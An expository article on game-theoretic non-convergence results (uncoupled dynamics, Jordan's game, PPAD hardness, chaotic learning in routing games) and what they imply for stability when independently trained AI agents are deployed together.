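# What Non-Convergence Theorems Imply for Independently Trained and Deployed AI Agents

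## What the theorems say, and what they assume

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring what each player gets from every combination of actions. Economists developed the theory with firms, bidders and voters in mind, and computer scientists now apply it to software that learns. AI agents are natural players when separate companies train them and then release them into the same markets and websites.

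Several theorems about learning in games show, roughly, that players who know only their own payoffs have no guarantee of ever settling into a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome. This may mean that agents trained separately will behave erratically when deployed together, but whether it does depends a good deal on what the theorems assume.

### A game with two entrances

Suppose a website has two entrances, A and B. Each round, one company's scraping agent tries to copy the site's content through one entrance, while another company's blocking agent guards one. If they choose the same entrance, the blocker gets 1 and the scraper gets 0. If they choose different entrances, the payoffs are reversed. No pair of definite choices can last, because one agent would always do better by switching.

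They can still reach a standstill by using mixed strategies, which are rules that pick among actions with fixed probabilities. If both agents pick A half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property for every player is called a Nash equilibrium. John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may use mixed strategies.

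Now suppose a catch at entrance A is worth 2 to the blocker instead of 1. In equilibrium, the blocker still guards A half the time, even though catches there are now worth more. The scraper's payoffs haven't changed, so one half is still the probability that makes the scraper indifferent between the entrances. The scraper, however, now uses A only a third of the time, because the blocker then expects 2/3 from guarding either entrance. Each player's equilibrium mix depends on the *other* player's payoffs, and much of what follows results from this.

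An equilibrium is a resting place, and the definition leaves open how anyone gets there. A learning dynamic fills the gap: it is a rule that says how each player's strategy changes as play goes on. Here is a simple one for the original game. Let $x$ be the probability that the blocker guards A and $y$ the probability that the scraper uses A, and let each agent shift probability towards the action that currently pays it better, at a speed equal to the advantage. Then

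$$\dot x = 2y - 1, \qquad \dot y = 1 - 2x,$$

where the dot stands for rate of change. If the two agents start near the middle, the pair $(x, y)$ circles the point (½, ½) for ever. The blocker chases and the scraper runs. Convergence means the approach of play to one fixed point, where it then stays, and day-to-day play here does not converge. Its long-run average does, to exactly one half for each agent. The two are easy to confuse, and the theorems below concern day-to-day play.

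Each of these two equations uses only one agent's payoffs. A learning dynamic is called uncoupled when each player's change depends on everyone's play and on their own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Independently trained agents, meaning agents whose developers did not train them together or share their objectives, look uncoupled almost by construction. The scraper's developer rewards it for scraped pages and has no access to the blocker's reward function, so the blocker affects the scraper's training only through its actions.

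Developers often go further and treat the other agents as part of the environment. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls this the standard justification for applying single-agent methods where several agents interact. The justification is sound while the other agents' behavior stays fixed, but it fails when they are learning too.

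### Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem

The central result on uncoupled learning comes from the game theorists Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They considered every rule of the form

$$\dot x_i = F_i(x; u_i) \quad \text{for each player } i.$$

Here $x$ lists the current mixed strategies of all the players and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. This is generous to the learners, since each sees everyone's exact probabilities and not just the actions they happen to play. But the rule is also strict, because a player's next move can depend only on $x$ and $u_i$, which makes the rule deterministic and memoryless. In particular, a player can't use $u_j$ for any other player $j$. Hart and Mas-Colell thought this the natural restriction, because what other people do is much easier to observe than why they do it.

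They considered only families of games in which each game has a single Nash equilibrium, reasoning that such games should be the easiest to learn. A rule is Nash-convergent on a family if, in every game of the family, the equilibrium is a rest point and play converges to it from every starting point. They also require the functions $F_i$ to be continuously differentiable and the rest point to be stable. Stability is defined using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how a small displacement of each player's strategy affects the rate at which each player's strategy changes. All its eigenvalues at the rest point must have negative real parts, which makes small displacements die away exponentially.

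By the theorem, there is a game for which no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on any family containing that game and all games with payoffs within ε of its own. This holds for every ε > 0, however small.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not assume that the players are sensible. Earlier negative results, going back to Lloyd Shapley in 1964, covered rules under which players move roughly towards higher payoffs, which left open the possibility that a cleverer or stranger rule would converge. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers the stranger rules too. They also pointed out that convergence is possible without the informational restriction. The rule "move straight towards the equilibrium of this game" always converges, but a player has to know everyone's payoffs to follow it.

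### Jordan's game

The shorter of Hart and Mas-Colell's two proofs for particular games uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. The players sit in a ring, and each has two actions. Player $i$ gets $a_i$ for playing the first action while the next player plays the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if both choose the same action. In Jordan's game every $a_i$ equals 1. Hart and Mas-Colell let the three numbers vary slightly around 1, which produces the neighbourhood of games that the theorem needs.

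Three players in a ring can't all differ from their neighbours with only two actions to go round, so any equilibrium has to be mixed. Write $x_i$ for the probability that player $i$ plays the first action. Player 3, who looks to player 1, expects $a_3(1 - x_1)$ from the first action and $x_1$ from the second. Player 3 is willing to mix only if these are equal, which gives

$$x_1 = \frac{a_3}{1 + a_3},$$

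and in the same way $a_1$ determines $x_2$ and $a_2$ determines $x_3$. When $a_3$ is 1, player 1's equilibrium probability is 0.500. When $a_3$ is 1.1, it is about 0.524. Player 1's own payoffs are identical in the two cases.

Suppose, then, that some uncoupled rule did converge in all of these games. Fix $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and let only $a_3$ vary. The equilibrium is then $(y, ½, ½)$ with $y = a_3/(1 + a_3)$, and $y$ sweeps through every value near ½ as $a_3$ sweeps through the values near 1. Each of these points is a rest point in its own game, so player 1's speed there is zero. But player 1 has the same payoff function in all of these games and therefore follows the same rule in all of them. Hence, in Jordan's game itself,

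$$F_1(y, ½, ½; u_1) = 0 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ near } ½.$$

If only player 1 moves off the equilibrium, player 1's speed stays at zero. The derivative of that speed with respect to player 1's own position is therefore zero. The same argument applies to the other two players, so every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The diagonal entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here sum to zero. Their real parts therefore can't all be negative, and the equilibrium can't be stable in the sense the definition requires.

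*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) extends the argument to games played with quantum states and gives a clear intuition for it. A player cannot distinguish the actual game from nearby games whose equilibria lie elsewhere, and so has to stay put at all of those positions. When no player corrects their own displacement, nothing pulls the system back.

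Hart and Mas-Colell show that each row of the Jacobian has at most one nonzero entry, the one for the next player in the ring. If those three entries are $c$, $d$ and $e$, the eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$, and at least one has a positive real part unless the product is zero. Under the rule from the website example, players shift towards whichever option has the higher payoff. In Jordan's game this rule is $\dot x_i = 1 - 2x_{i+1}$, so all three entries are −2 and the eigenvalues are −2 and $1 \pm 1.73i$. If all three players start away from equilibrium by the same amount in the same direction, they return to it. From any other nearby start they spiral outwards, and the displacement grows roughly like $e^t$.

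Under the theorem, each smooth uncoupled rule fails in some game close to Jordan's, but which game that is depends on the rule. For example, the rule $\dot x_i = ½ - x_i$, which drifts towards one half whatever happens, is smooth and uncoupled, and it reaches the equilibrium of Jordan's game. It fails in the game with $a_3 = 1.1$ because it still leads player 1 to 0.500, which is no longer the equilibrium value. A developer who knew exactly which game an agent would face, including the other players' payoffs, could build in the right answer. The theorem matters when the developer has to prepare the agent for a range of games without being able to tell which of them it is in.

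It is unclear how wide that range has to be. Hart and Mas-Colell list special families of games on which some uncoupled rule always reaches the set of Nash equilibria, including two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The website game with equal payoffs is effectively zero-sum, although the simple rule given for it only circles. They read these exceptions as confirming the diagnosis, because if I know that a game is zero-sum, I can work out your payoffs from mine. However, they also remark that the proof depends very little on the details of Jordan's game. The diagonal of the Jacobian sums to zero at any equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability, provided that the family contains suitable neighbours of the game.

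The result also depends on the assumption that the rules have no memory. Player 1 can't see $a_3$ but might infer it from how player 3 moves over time, which is impossible under a rule that uses only current positions. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), uncoupled rules with some extra internal state can learn the mixed equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

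The theorem establishes only that the equilibrium does not attract play in the required way. It leaves open where play goes instead, how far it strays and whether anyone is worse off as a result. Players with this information can still be in equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that players are in a Nash equilibrium if each knows everyone's strategies, knows their own payoffs and (as the setting assumes) responds rationally. An uncoupled player has exactly that information, but it is not enough to bring play to the equilibrium in the first place.

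### Players who know everything

That proof relies heavily on uncoupledness, so it does not cover players who know each other's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction. Its theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule that takes the players from one set of mixed strategies to the next, whatever the players know. The only other condition on the rule itself is that it never moves the players away from a Nash equilibrium.

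The paper also uses a demanding notion of convergence. It requires a function (called a Lyapunov function) that assigns a height to every combination of strategies, such that play always moves downhill unless it is already at an equilibrium. Equilibria that form one connected piece must all have the same height.

They prove that for some games no rule meets these conditions. The proof uses a two-player game devised by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in which each player has three actions. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

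| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is full of ties. If the column player picks column 2, the row player gets 0 from every row. Because of such coincidences the equilibria are not isolated points but join up into a closed loop, and the loop is what makes the proof work. The space of all mixed strategies is a solid lump without holes. If a height function of the required kind existed, play would carry the entire lump down into a thin tube around the loop. A tube closed into a ring has a hole through it, and a continuous flow cannot turn a solid lump into something with a hole. So no such function exists. (The tool that makes this rigorous, the Conley index, is a way of counting holes that doesn't depend on which neighbourhood of the loop one looks at.)

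Milionis and colleagues presented this result as undermining the Nash equilibrium itself, and in particular the familiar defence that players will eventually reach it. The result is correct, but it is narrower than it sounds, for two reasons.

One assumption is that the game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain ties that almost any small change would break. Milionis and colleagues acknowledged this and proved that every non-degenerate game has a convergent dynamic. They also gave a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy. This version covers a set of games that is not negligibly small, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) puts the workable ε at up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. However, it assumes that every approximate equilibrium is a rest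 point, which is a strong assumption about learners because they must stay put even when they could clearly do somewhat better.

The other reason is the theorem's strict definition of convergence. In an example from the 2023 paper, every point on the rim of a disc is a rest point, and every point inside moves straight up until it hits the rim. Every path ends at a rest point, which most people would call convergence. Yet there is no height function, because a path that starts just above the bottom of the rim ends at the top. The bottom and top belong to the same connected set of rest points, so they would need the same height, but the height would also have to fall along the path between them. The strict definition has some justification, since a small nudge from the bottom of the rim can lead all the way to the top. Still, a rule of this kind takes the players to an equilibrium from every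 start, even though it does not converge in the theorem's sense.

### The computational obstacle

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the 2023 theorem, address both points in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They argue that the proof needs both the degenerate game and the strong notion of convergence. If convergence only requires every path to end at a Nash equilibrium, convergent rules exist for every game, including degenerate ones. The simplest rule picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it from any starting point. They also describe a more elaborate rule for non-degenerate games, which divides the space of strategies into regions with an equilibrium in each and steers play accordingly.

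Nobody can follow these rules without already having the answer. Biggar and colleagues state this problem precisely using computational complexity. Finding a Nash equilibrium, even for two players, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class are search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. "Fast" means that the running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, and P is the class of problems that computers can solve fast in this sense. If P equalled PPAD, a fast method for finding equilibria would exist, but complexity theorists consider that unlikely.

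If players could compute each step of the walk-straight rule quickly, anyone could find the rule's direction at a single point, draw the line, and know that an equilibrium lies on it. Biggar and colleagues prove that searching a given line for equilibria is fast, so one step would be enough to find an equilibrium quickly, and P would equal PPAD. For the rule with the regions, they derive a different collapse of complexity classes that is equally hard to believe.

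They conjecture that this is general: if some rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, and players can compute each of its steps fast, then P equals PPAD. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not settle the conjecture, because a rule might be fast to compute at every step and still need an astronomical number of steps. They prove a weaker version for rules that come with a height function that is also fast to compute. They also give a reason to expect that proving the full conjecture will take a long time. Nearly all such proofs only query the hypothetical rule, and that approach probably can't work here, because any feasible number of queries to a convergent rule can fail to reveal anything about where the equilibria are.

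The unproved part may matter less for AI agents than it seems, because a rule that takes an astronomical number of steps to converge is useless in practice. And if feasible, deterministic rules did bring agents close to equilibrium quickly in every game, a single computer could find the equilibrium by simulating all the agents, which would again make P equal to PPAD. This argument holds even if the agents know each other's payoffs, so sharing objectives would not avoid the problem. But it is a worst-case argument about how difficulty grows with the size of the game, so particular games can still be easy. The website game, for example, can be solved with a line of algebra.

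The 2003 result bears most directly on agents from separate developers, because the obstacle it identifies is what the agents don't know about each other. Uncoupled rules cannot guarantee Nash equilibrium, which involves no coordination because each player randomises alone. Yet some uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibrium, a looser notion in which the players' actions may depend on one another, as if a mediator had recommended them. Hart and Mas-Colell tentatively proposed an informal "Coordination Conservation Law", which they did not prove. It says that if the notion of equilibrium has no coordination built into it, the learning rule must contain some. Developers who share nothing have put no coordination into their agents' learning rules. Unless a looser standard than Nash equilibrium is good enough for their agents, or someone supplies coordination through shared information,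 joint training or the rules of the game, they have no general guarantee that play will settle.

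## The case for expecting instability

The lack of a guarantee that play will settle is not yet a reason to think it won't. To get from one to the other takes several further premises, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers keep their agents' objectives private.
2. Once deployed, the agents adapt to one another, and they keep adapting for as long as they could do better.
3. The games they meet vary, and nobody chose those games for their good behaviour.
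4. No uncoupled learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.
5. So some deployments will not settle.

Only the fourth line is a theorem, which Hart and Mas-Colell proved for smooth rules without memory. Outside those conditions, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Biggar and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that any rule with easily computed steps reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. The first three lines are empirical claims about the AI industry that may be true of some markets but not others.

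The condition "for as long as they could do better" is important. Under the rule that drifts towards one half whatever happens, play settles in every game, though usually at a point where some player could gain by changing strategy. The theorem therefore implies instability only if we assume that agents, or the developers who retrain them, pursue such gains. That seems reasonable for competing firms, but it is an assumption about people and budgets.

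The argument depends even more on the claim about the variety of games. Each rule fails in some game, but agents may never meet those games, for instance if they only ever play two-player zero-sum games. The argument is stronger because the failures need no fine-tuning. In Jordan's ring, the equilibrium repels players who shift towards the better-paying action for every positive choice of the payoffs $a_i$. The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $-(1+a_1)(1+a_2)(1+a_3)$, and two of them always have a positive real part. A market with this structure would therefore be unstable for these learners whatever the exact stakes. The theorem does not show how often agents meet such a structure.

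### Who expects instability in AI systems

Hammond, Chan and colleagues give the fullest statement of this worry for AI in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of agents fail, and they expect adaptive agents to produce behaviour that is "difficult to predict or control". They also support two of the premises above, writing that developers build and test today's systems "in isolation" and that agents that adapt while deployed will have a competitive advantage over those that don't.

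The case for expecting instability rests mostly on examples. One is Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and reward how much each action is worth. A single Q-learner in a fixed environment is certain to find the best policy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle forever. Another example is the second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid and bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Software that adjusts bids automatically can fail to settle on those values, so the auction no longer produces the honest bids its designers wanted. The report goes further on chaos, stating that it "can become the norm as the number of agents increases".

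Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems, and that most of the research covered small abstract games with simple learning algorithms. They add that a cycle is not necessarily dangerous in itself. Not all of the report's several dozen authors endorsed every claim in it. The report is best read as a warning about a mechanism, since it doesn't estimate how often the mechanism will operate.

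*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) reports that training several agents at once routinely produces oscillations, abrupt shifts in performance and different equilibria from one run to the next. Convergence guarantees exist only under restrictive assumptions, such as a zero-sum game, and the paper calls chaos "a fundamental characteristic" of the field. However, part of the variation between runs is random, because agents explore at random and noise enters both their environments and their training updates. The paper builds its method around this noise, but the deterministic theorems leave it out, so an erratic training curve is not by itself evidence for the argument above.

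### Cycles, chaos and undecidability

Play that never settles can still be easy to predict. In the website game, each loop takes π units of time, so anyone who times one accurately can predict where the two agents will be many loops later.

When two numbers describe the state of play and both change smoothly, the possible instability is limited. Milionis and colleagues recall that every path then approaches a point, a loop, or a slightly more complex combination of the two, because paths in a plane can't cross. With three or more numbers, paths have room to pass around each other, and play can be chaotic, meaning that it is deterministic but tiny differences at the start grow until long-run prediction fails. This growth is typically exponential, so measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only a fixed number of rounds.

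A stranger kind of unpredictability would survive even perfect measurement. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied the replicator dynamic, a learning rule under which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average. In symbols,

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T}\!Ax\right],$$

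where $x_i$ is the probability of action $i$ and $A$ is the table of payoffs. (The "no-regret" in the title refers to rules that do about as well in the long run as the best single fixed action would have done.) They proved that, in some two-player games, this rule can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Andrade and his co-authors started from earlier work on fluid flow, in which mathematicians had constructed polynomial equations whose motion on a 17-dimensional sphere imitates a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. They extended the equations to the surrounding space so that nearby paths are drawn onto the sphere, and shifted the system to make all the coordinates positive. They then used a known translation to turn the equations into the replicator dynamic of a particular game. The players' starting strategies in this game encode a program's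 input, and play enters a certain region of strategies exactly when the program halts with a certain output.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every starting point and region in this game, whether play will ever enter the region, even given the exact payoffs and starting point.

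The games in the proof are extremely contrived. The bound on the number of actions is $\binom{76}{18} + 1$, or about 125 quadrillion, although Andrade and colleagues think a smaller game would probably do. Both players must start from the same strategy, with exactly the right probabilities, and time must be continuous. Andrade and colleagues could make the step-by-step version of the rule imitate only computations with a known limit on their length, because the error from taking steps can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. A forecaster can predict the outcome of these computations by running the game to the end.

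Two further points reduce what the theorem implies for deployed agents. First, it concerns only questions with no time limit. Whether play will enter some region in the next thousand rounds is always decidable, since one can simulate a thousand rounds. Second, the theorem does not by itself show that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable. Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is because they describe it as a special case of the undecidable question, but special cases of an undecidable question are often easy to decide. The regions in their proof represent halted programs and have no stated connection with equilibria. The theorem does rule out a general method for answering every question about the long-run course of learning, though Andrade and colleagues note that particular games and rules may be exceptions.

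### Steps that are too large

Training happens in steps, and steps can cause instability that has nothing to do with what agents know about each other. Suppose that a great many navigation agents each pick one of two identical roads every morning. Let $x$ be the share on route 1, and let the cost of a road equal its load, so that the costs are $x$ and $1-x$. The equilibrium is an even split, which also gives the lowest total cost. Overnight, all the agents shift towards the road that was cheaper:

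$$\text{logit}(x') = \text{logit}(x) - k(2x-1), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Here $x'$ is the new share, $2x-1$ is the difference in cost, and $k$ measures how strongly the agents react to that difference. This rule, called multiplicative weights, is the discrete-time version of the replicator dynamic.

Suppose 60% of the traffic starts on route 1. If $k=2$, that share falls to about 0.501 the next day, and the traffic is almost evenly split. If $k=8$, the agents react so strongly to congestion that route 1's share drops to 0.23. Route 2 is now congested, so most of them switch back and route 1's share rises to 0.96, then falls to 0.015 the day after. The traffic approaches a two-day cycle, with about 98% of it on one route one day and on the other route the next.

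Near the even split, each update multiplies any displacement by $1-k/2$. Displacements shrink only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $k$ to be between 0 and 4. At $k=8$ the factor is −3, so each update overshoots the even split by three times the previous error.

The rule is uncoupled, but it still converges in this game when the steps are small, so Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not explain the instability. The agents all have the same goal, a clear road, and telling them each other's payoffs would change nothing.

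*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) showed that the risk of instability grows with the number of agents. If a road's cost is the number of agents on it, $k$ is roughly $\varepsilon N$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of agents. Even a learning rate as low as 0.001 becomes unstable at about 4,000 agents. When the roads differ, so that the equilibrium split is uneven, a large enough population produces chaos instead of a two-day cycle. In both cases, if costs rise in proportion to load, the long-run average share on each road still equals the equilibrium share exactly, so these averages would not reveal the instability.

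"Chaos" in these theorems has a technical meaning. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) uses Li–Yorke chaos, named after Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. This requires an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two come arbitrarily close and then drift apart, infinitely often. The set can be a negligible fraction of all starting points, so a system can be chaotic in this sense even if almost every starting point leads to a plain cycle.

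In some games the chaos is much harder to avoid. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a simpler learning rule, gradient descent. Each day, the share $x$ of traffic on route 1 falls by route 1's cost minus route 2's. Route 2 always costs 2/3. Route 1 costs $2x/3$ until it carries 70% of the traffic, after which its cost rises by 5 per unit of $x$. Starting from $x=0.1$, the share goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then back to 0.1. Li and Yorke proved that a three-step cycle in a system like this one implies chaos.

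A short calculation shows that typical starts are affected too. The gap between two nearby shares, both starting between 0.1 and 0.9, shrinks to a third on a day when both are below 0.7 and grows fourfold on a day when both are above it. A day below 0.7 is always followed by a day at or above it, so the gap grows overall, by an average of about 38% a day. An error of one in a million in the starting share makes the forecast useless within about 40 days. Yet from almost every start, the share spends three sevenths of its days below 0.7 in the long run and four sevenths above it. A forecaster can therefore estimate quite precisely how many bad days to expect next year, even though the outcome on any particular day is unpredictable. Piliouras and colleagues recommend describing chaotic play through long-run frequencies like these.

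### The price of overshooting

The same paper contains a theorem on how much large steps can raise costs. It assumes two identical routes, each with cost $x^p$, where $x$ is the share of traffic using it. The agents form a continuum, so no single agent affects the costs. They all use multiplicative weights with the same fixed learning rate, see the costs of both routes and update at the same time. The result depends on the effective step $a$, which is roughly $\varepsilon N^p$ and corresponds to $k$ above.

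The even split is stable if $a$ is below $2^{p+1}/p$, which is 4 when $p=1$. Above that threshold, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. As $a$ grows without limit, nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day, and the ratio of average cost to the lowest possible cost tends to $2^p$. By comparison, in routing games of this general kind, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost grows only about as fast as $p/\ln p$. In the two-route game the equilibrium is optimal, so all of the excess cost comes from failing to converge to it.

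The factor $2^p$ is a limit, but when costs are steep, the average cost gets close to it soon after $a$ passes the threshold for cycling. When $p=1$, the cycle grows gradually from zero once $a$ passes 4, and at $a=8$ the average cost is about 1.9 times the optimum. When $p=4$, the threshold is 8, and just above it the cycle already puts about 97% of the traffic on one road, at roughly 14 times the optimal cost. The theorem's attractor is a regular alternation, although the paper calls it "chaotic" in one place. The paper's proof of chaos concerns the uneven game with the three-step cycle.

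Slower learning removes this instability and seems easy to arrange. Analysts usually scale costs to between 0 and 1 before applying multiplicative weights. On that scale, the effective step when $p=1$ is $\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))$, which stays below 4 unless the learning rate exceeds 0.98, a rate no sensible developer would pick. The "standard" learning rates that produce instability in the theorem are standard only for agents that react to delays in absolute units, such as minutes.

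Piliouras and colleagues anticipated this reply. They calculate that convergence is fastest at $\varepsilon \approx 2^p/(pN^p)$ and argue that independent agents could not find this rate because it depends on the total population and on how steeply delays rise. An agent that divides every delay by the delay in the worst possible jam will also hardly react to ordinary delays. With $m$ routes instead of two, the safe step size shrinks like $1/m^p$, and under the usual schedule of decreasing steps the time to converge grows at least like $m^{2p}$, which is a factor of a hundred million for ten routes and $p=4$.

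This answer is persuasive for large networks, but it overstates the need for precision. An agent's rate only has to be safely below the threshold, and a developer who guesses too low loses only speed. The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that all agents update together. If a random tenth of them updated each night, the even split would remain stable up to an effective step ten times as large.

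Other simple fixes have limits. Chotibut and colleagues found that shrinking the learning rate over time stabilises a population of fixed size, though possibly only after a very long chaotic period. If the population keeps growing as the learning rate shrinks, the chaos can last forever. According to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), complex behaviour also persists when agents have different learning rates or adjust them as they go, while a rule that gives older payoffs less and less weight can avoid chaos under certain conditions.

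The threshold depends on the whole population of agents, and when the agents come from separate developers, no single developer decides how large that population will be. With costs in absolute units, a learning rate of 0.001 is safe when a thousand agents share the two roads but unsafe when ten thousand do.

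## The case that the theorems do not reach these agents

A developer could accept all of these theorems and still doubt that they apply to deployed agents. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem concerns what smooth, deterministic rules without memory can guarantee across a neighbourhood of games. Deployed agents play particular games, keep a record of past rounds and choose partly at random, and some reason about their opponents. Any one of these differences might put them outside the theorem's scope.

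### One game or a whole family

A rule that fails in some games may still work in others, as the drift towards one half does in Jordan's game. Two companies whose agents meet in one market therefore need only a pair of rules that settles in that market.

A small shortfall also counts as a failure under the theorem. When $a_3$ is 1.1, the same drift gives player 3 a payoff of 0.525, while always playing the first action would give 0.55, a difference many developers would never notice.

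Stakes change, sometimes by a lot, which answers both points. If $a_3$ rises to 3, player 3 gets 1 under the same rule but could get 1.5. Player 1 would have to adjust to restore equilibrium, although its own payoffs haven't changed. An agent that suited last year's market can therefore be badly suited to this year's.

### Adding memory and randomness

The assumptions about memory and randomness make more difference. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies uncoupled players who can randomise and remember a limited number of past rounds. All players see each other's actions after each round. Their rules can't depend on the round number, so they can't use the opening rounds to communicate their payoffs in code.

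No player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether its own action is a best reply. This makes it hard for a group to play at random until it reaches an equilibrium and then stop randomising. Players who remember only the latest round can't solve this problem, even if the game has a pure equilibrium, in which every player uses a single definite action. One of the games that Hart and Mas-Colell use to prove this is, in effect, the website game with a third option, which can be thought of as a licence. The blocker's payoff is listed first.

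| | Scraper uses A | Scraper uses B | Scraper asks for licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocker guards A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Blocker guards B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Blocker offers licence** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is the deal in the bottom right corner. In each of the nine outcomes, at least one agent is already playing a best reply. That agent has to stay where it is because, for all it knows, the other agent's payoffs make the current outcome the only pure equilibrium. If both agents are at A, for example, only the scraper can move. If it asks for a licence, the blocker still gets 1 from guarding A, can't do better, and stays there, so the two agents never reach the deal.

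Remembering one more round is enough for players to reach a pure equilibrium in any game that has one, however many players there are. Each player repeats its action if no player changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action is a best reply to the others. Otherwise, it picks at random from all its actions. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it forever, because each player's action is a best reply and nobody has changed. From any other position, they have some chance of locking into an equilibrium within three rounds, so they eventually do.

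The original website game has no pure equilibrium, so the players have to find suitable frequencies. If they can recall more rounds, they can wait until everybody has repeated a block of rounds. Each player then checks whether the frequencies it played in the block are close to a best reply to the others' frequencies. If every player's frequencies pass, they all keep repeating the block, and the long-run averages approach an approximate equilibrium.

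Convergence is harder to achieve in the probabilities that players use from round to round. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no rule with finite recall can make these converge in every game. A player that can also store things can save the successful block and from then on randomise afresh each round, using the block's frequencies. An agent with a notes file has this kind of memory, so the 2003 impossibility result no longer holds for it. Some uncoupled rules do reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game whose payoffs stay within a known bound.

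Still, a company seems unlikely to deploy an agent that follows these rules. They work only if everybody uses them. A repetition prompts a test because all the players have adopted the same convention, and developers who share nothing have no such convention. The rules also require players to try actions that look terrible, such as selling a product for almost nothing. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that forbidding each player its currently worst action is enough to rule out convergence. In Jordan's ring, players have two actions, so this restriction forces everyone to play the currently better one, and play then misses the equilibrium. The search is also slow. If ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, the two-round rule needs about a million rounds on average, because random play has to land on that equilibrium, one of 1,024 outcomes, twice in a row.

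Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already devised a less blind search in 2003. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about its opponents' strategies, plays an almost-best reply to it, and frequently tests it against their recent actions. When a hypothesis fails, the player adopts a new one. Correct hypotheses usually pass, so play can stay near equilibrium for long stretches, but because each test uses limited data, a player will occasionally reject a correct hypothesis and restart the search. Hart and Mas-Colell expect that players who see only their own payoffs would have to keep experimenting even when they seem to be in equilibrium, and so could at best be near it most of the time.

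### Agents that forecast

A language-model agent can read the record of past rounds and work out what its opponent is likely to do next, so random search describes it poorly. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies Bayesian players, who also predict their opponents from past play. They start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies, update them by the rules of probability, and always choose what is best given those beliefs. Each player knows its own payoffs and need not know anyone else's. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, they learn to predict each other and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium.

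This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, the whole sequence of rounds in which players can react to the past, not of the single-round stage game. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. In a two-player version of the result, Kalai and Lehrer say beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

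A short calculation shows why a grain of truth is enough for prediction. If the blocker's prior gives probability $w$ to the scraper's actual strategy, then it gives every possible course of play at least $w$ times its true probability. We can measure the error of each round's forecast by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The expected errors, added up over all rounds, are at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 6.9 for $w = 0.001$. Each round in which the blocker is wrong by more than 0.1 about the probability that the scraper uses A adds at least 0.02 to this total, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 345, however long the game lasts.

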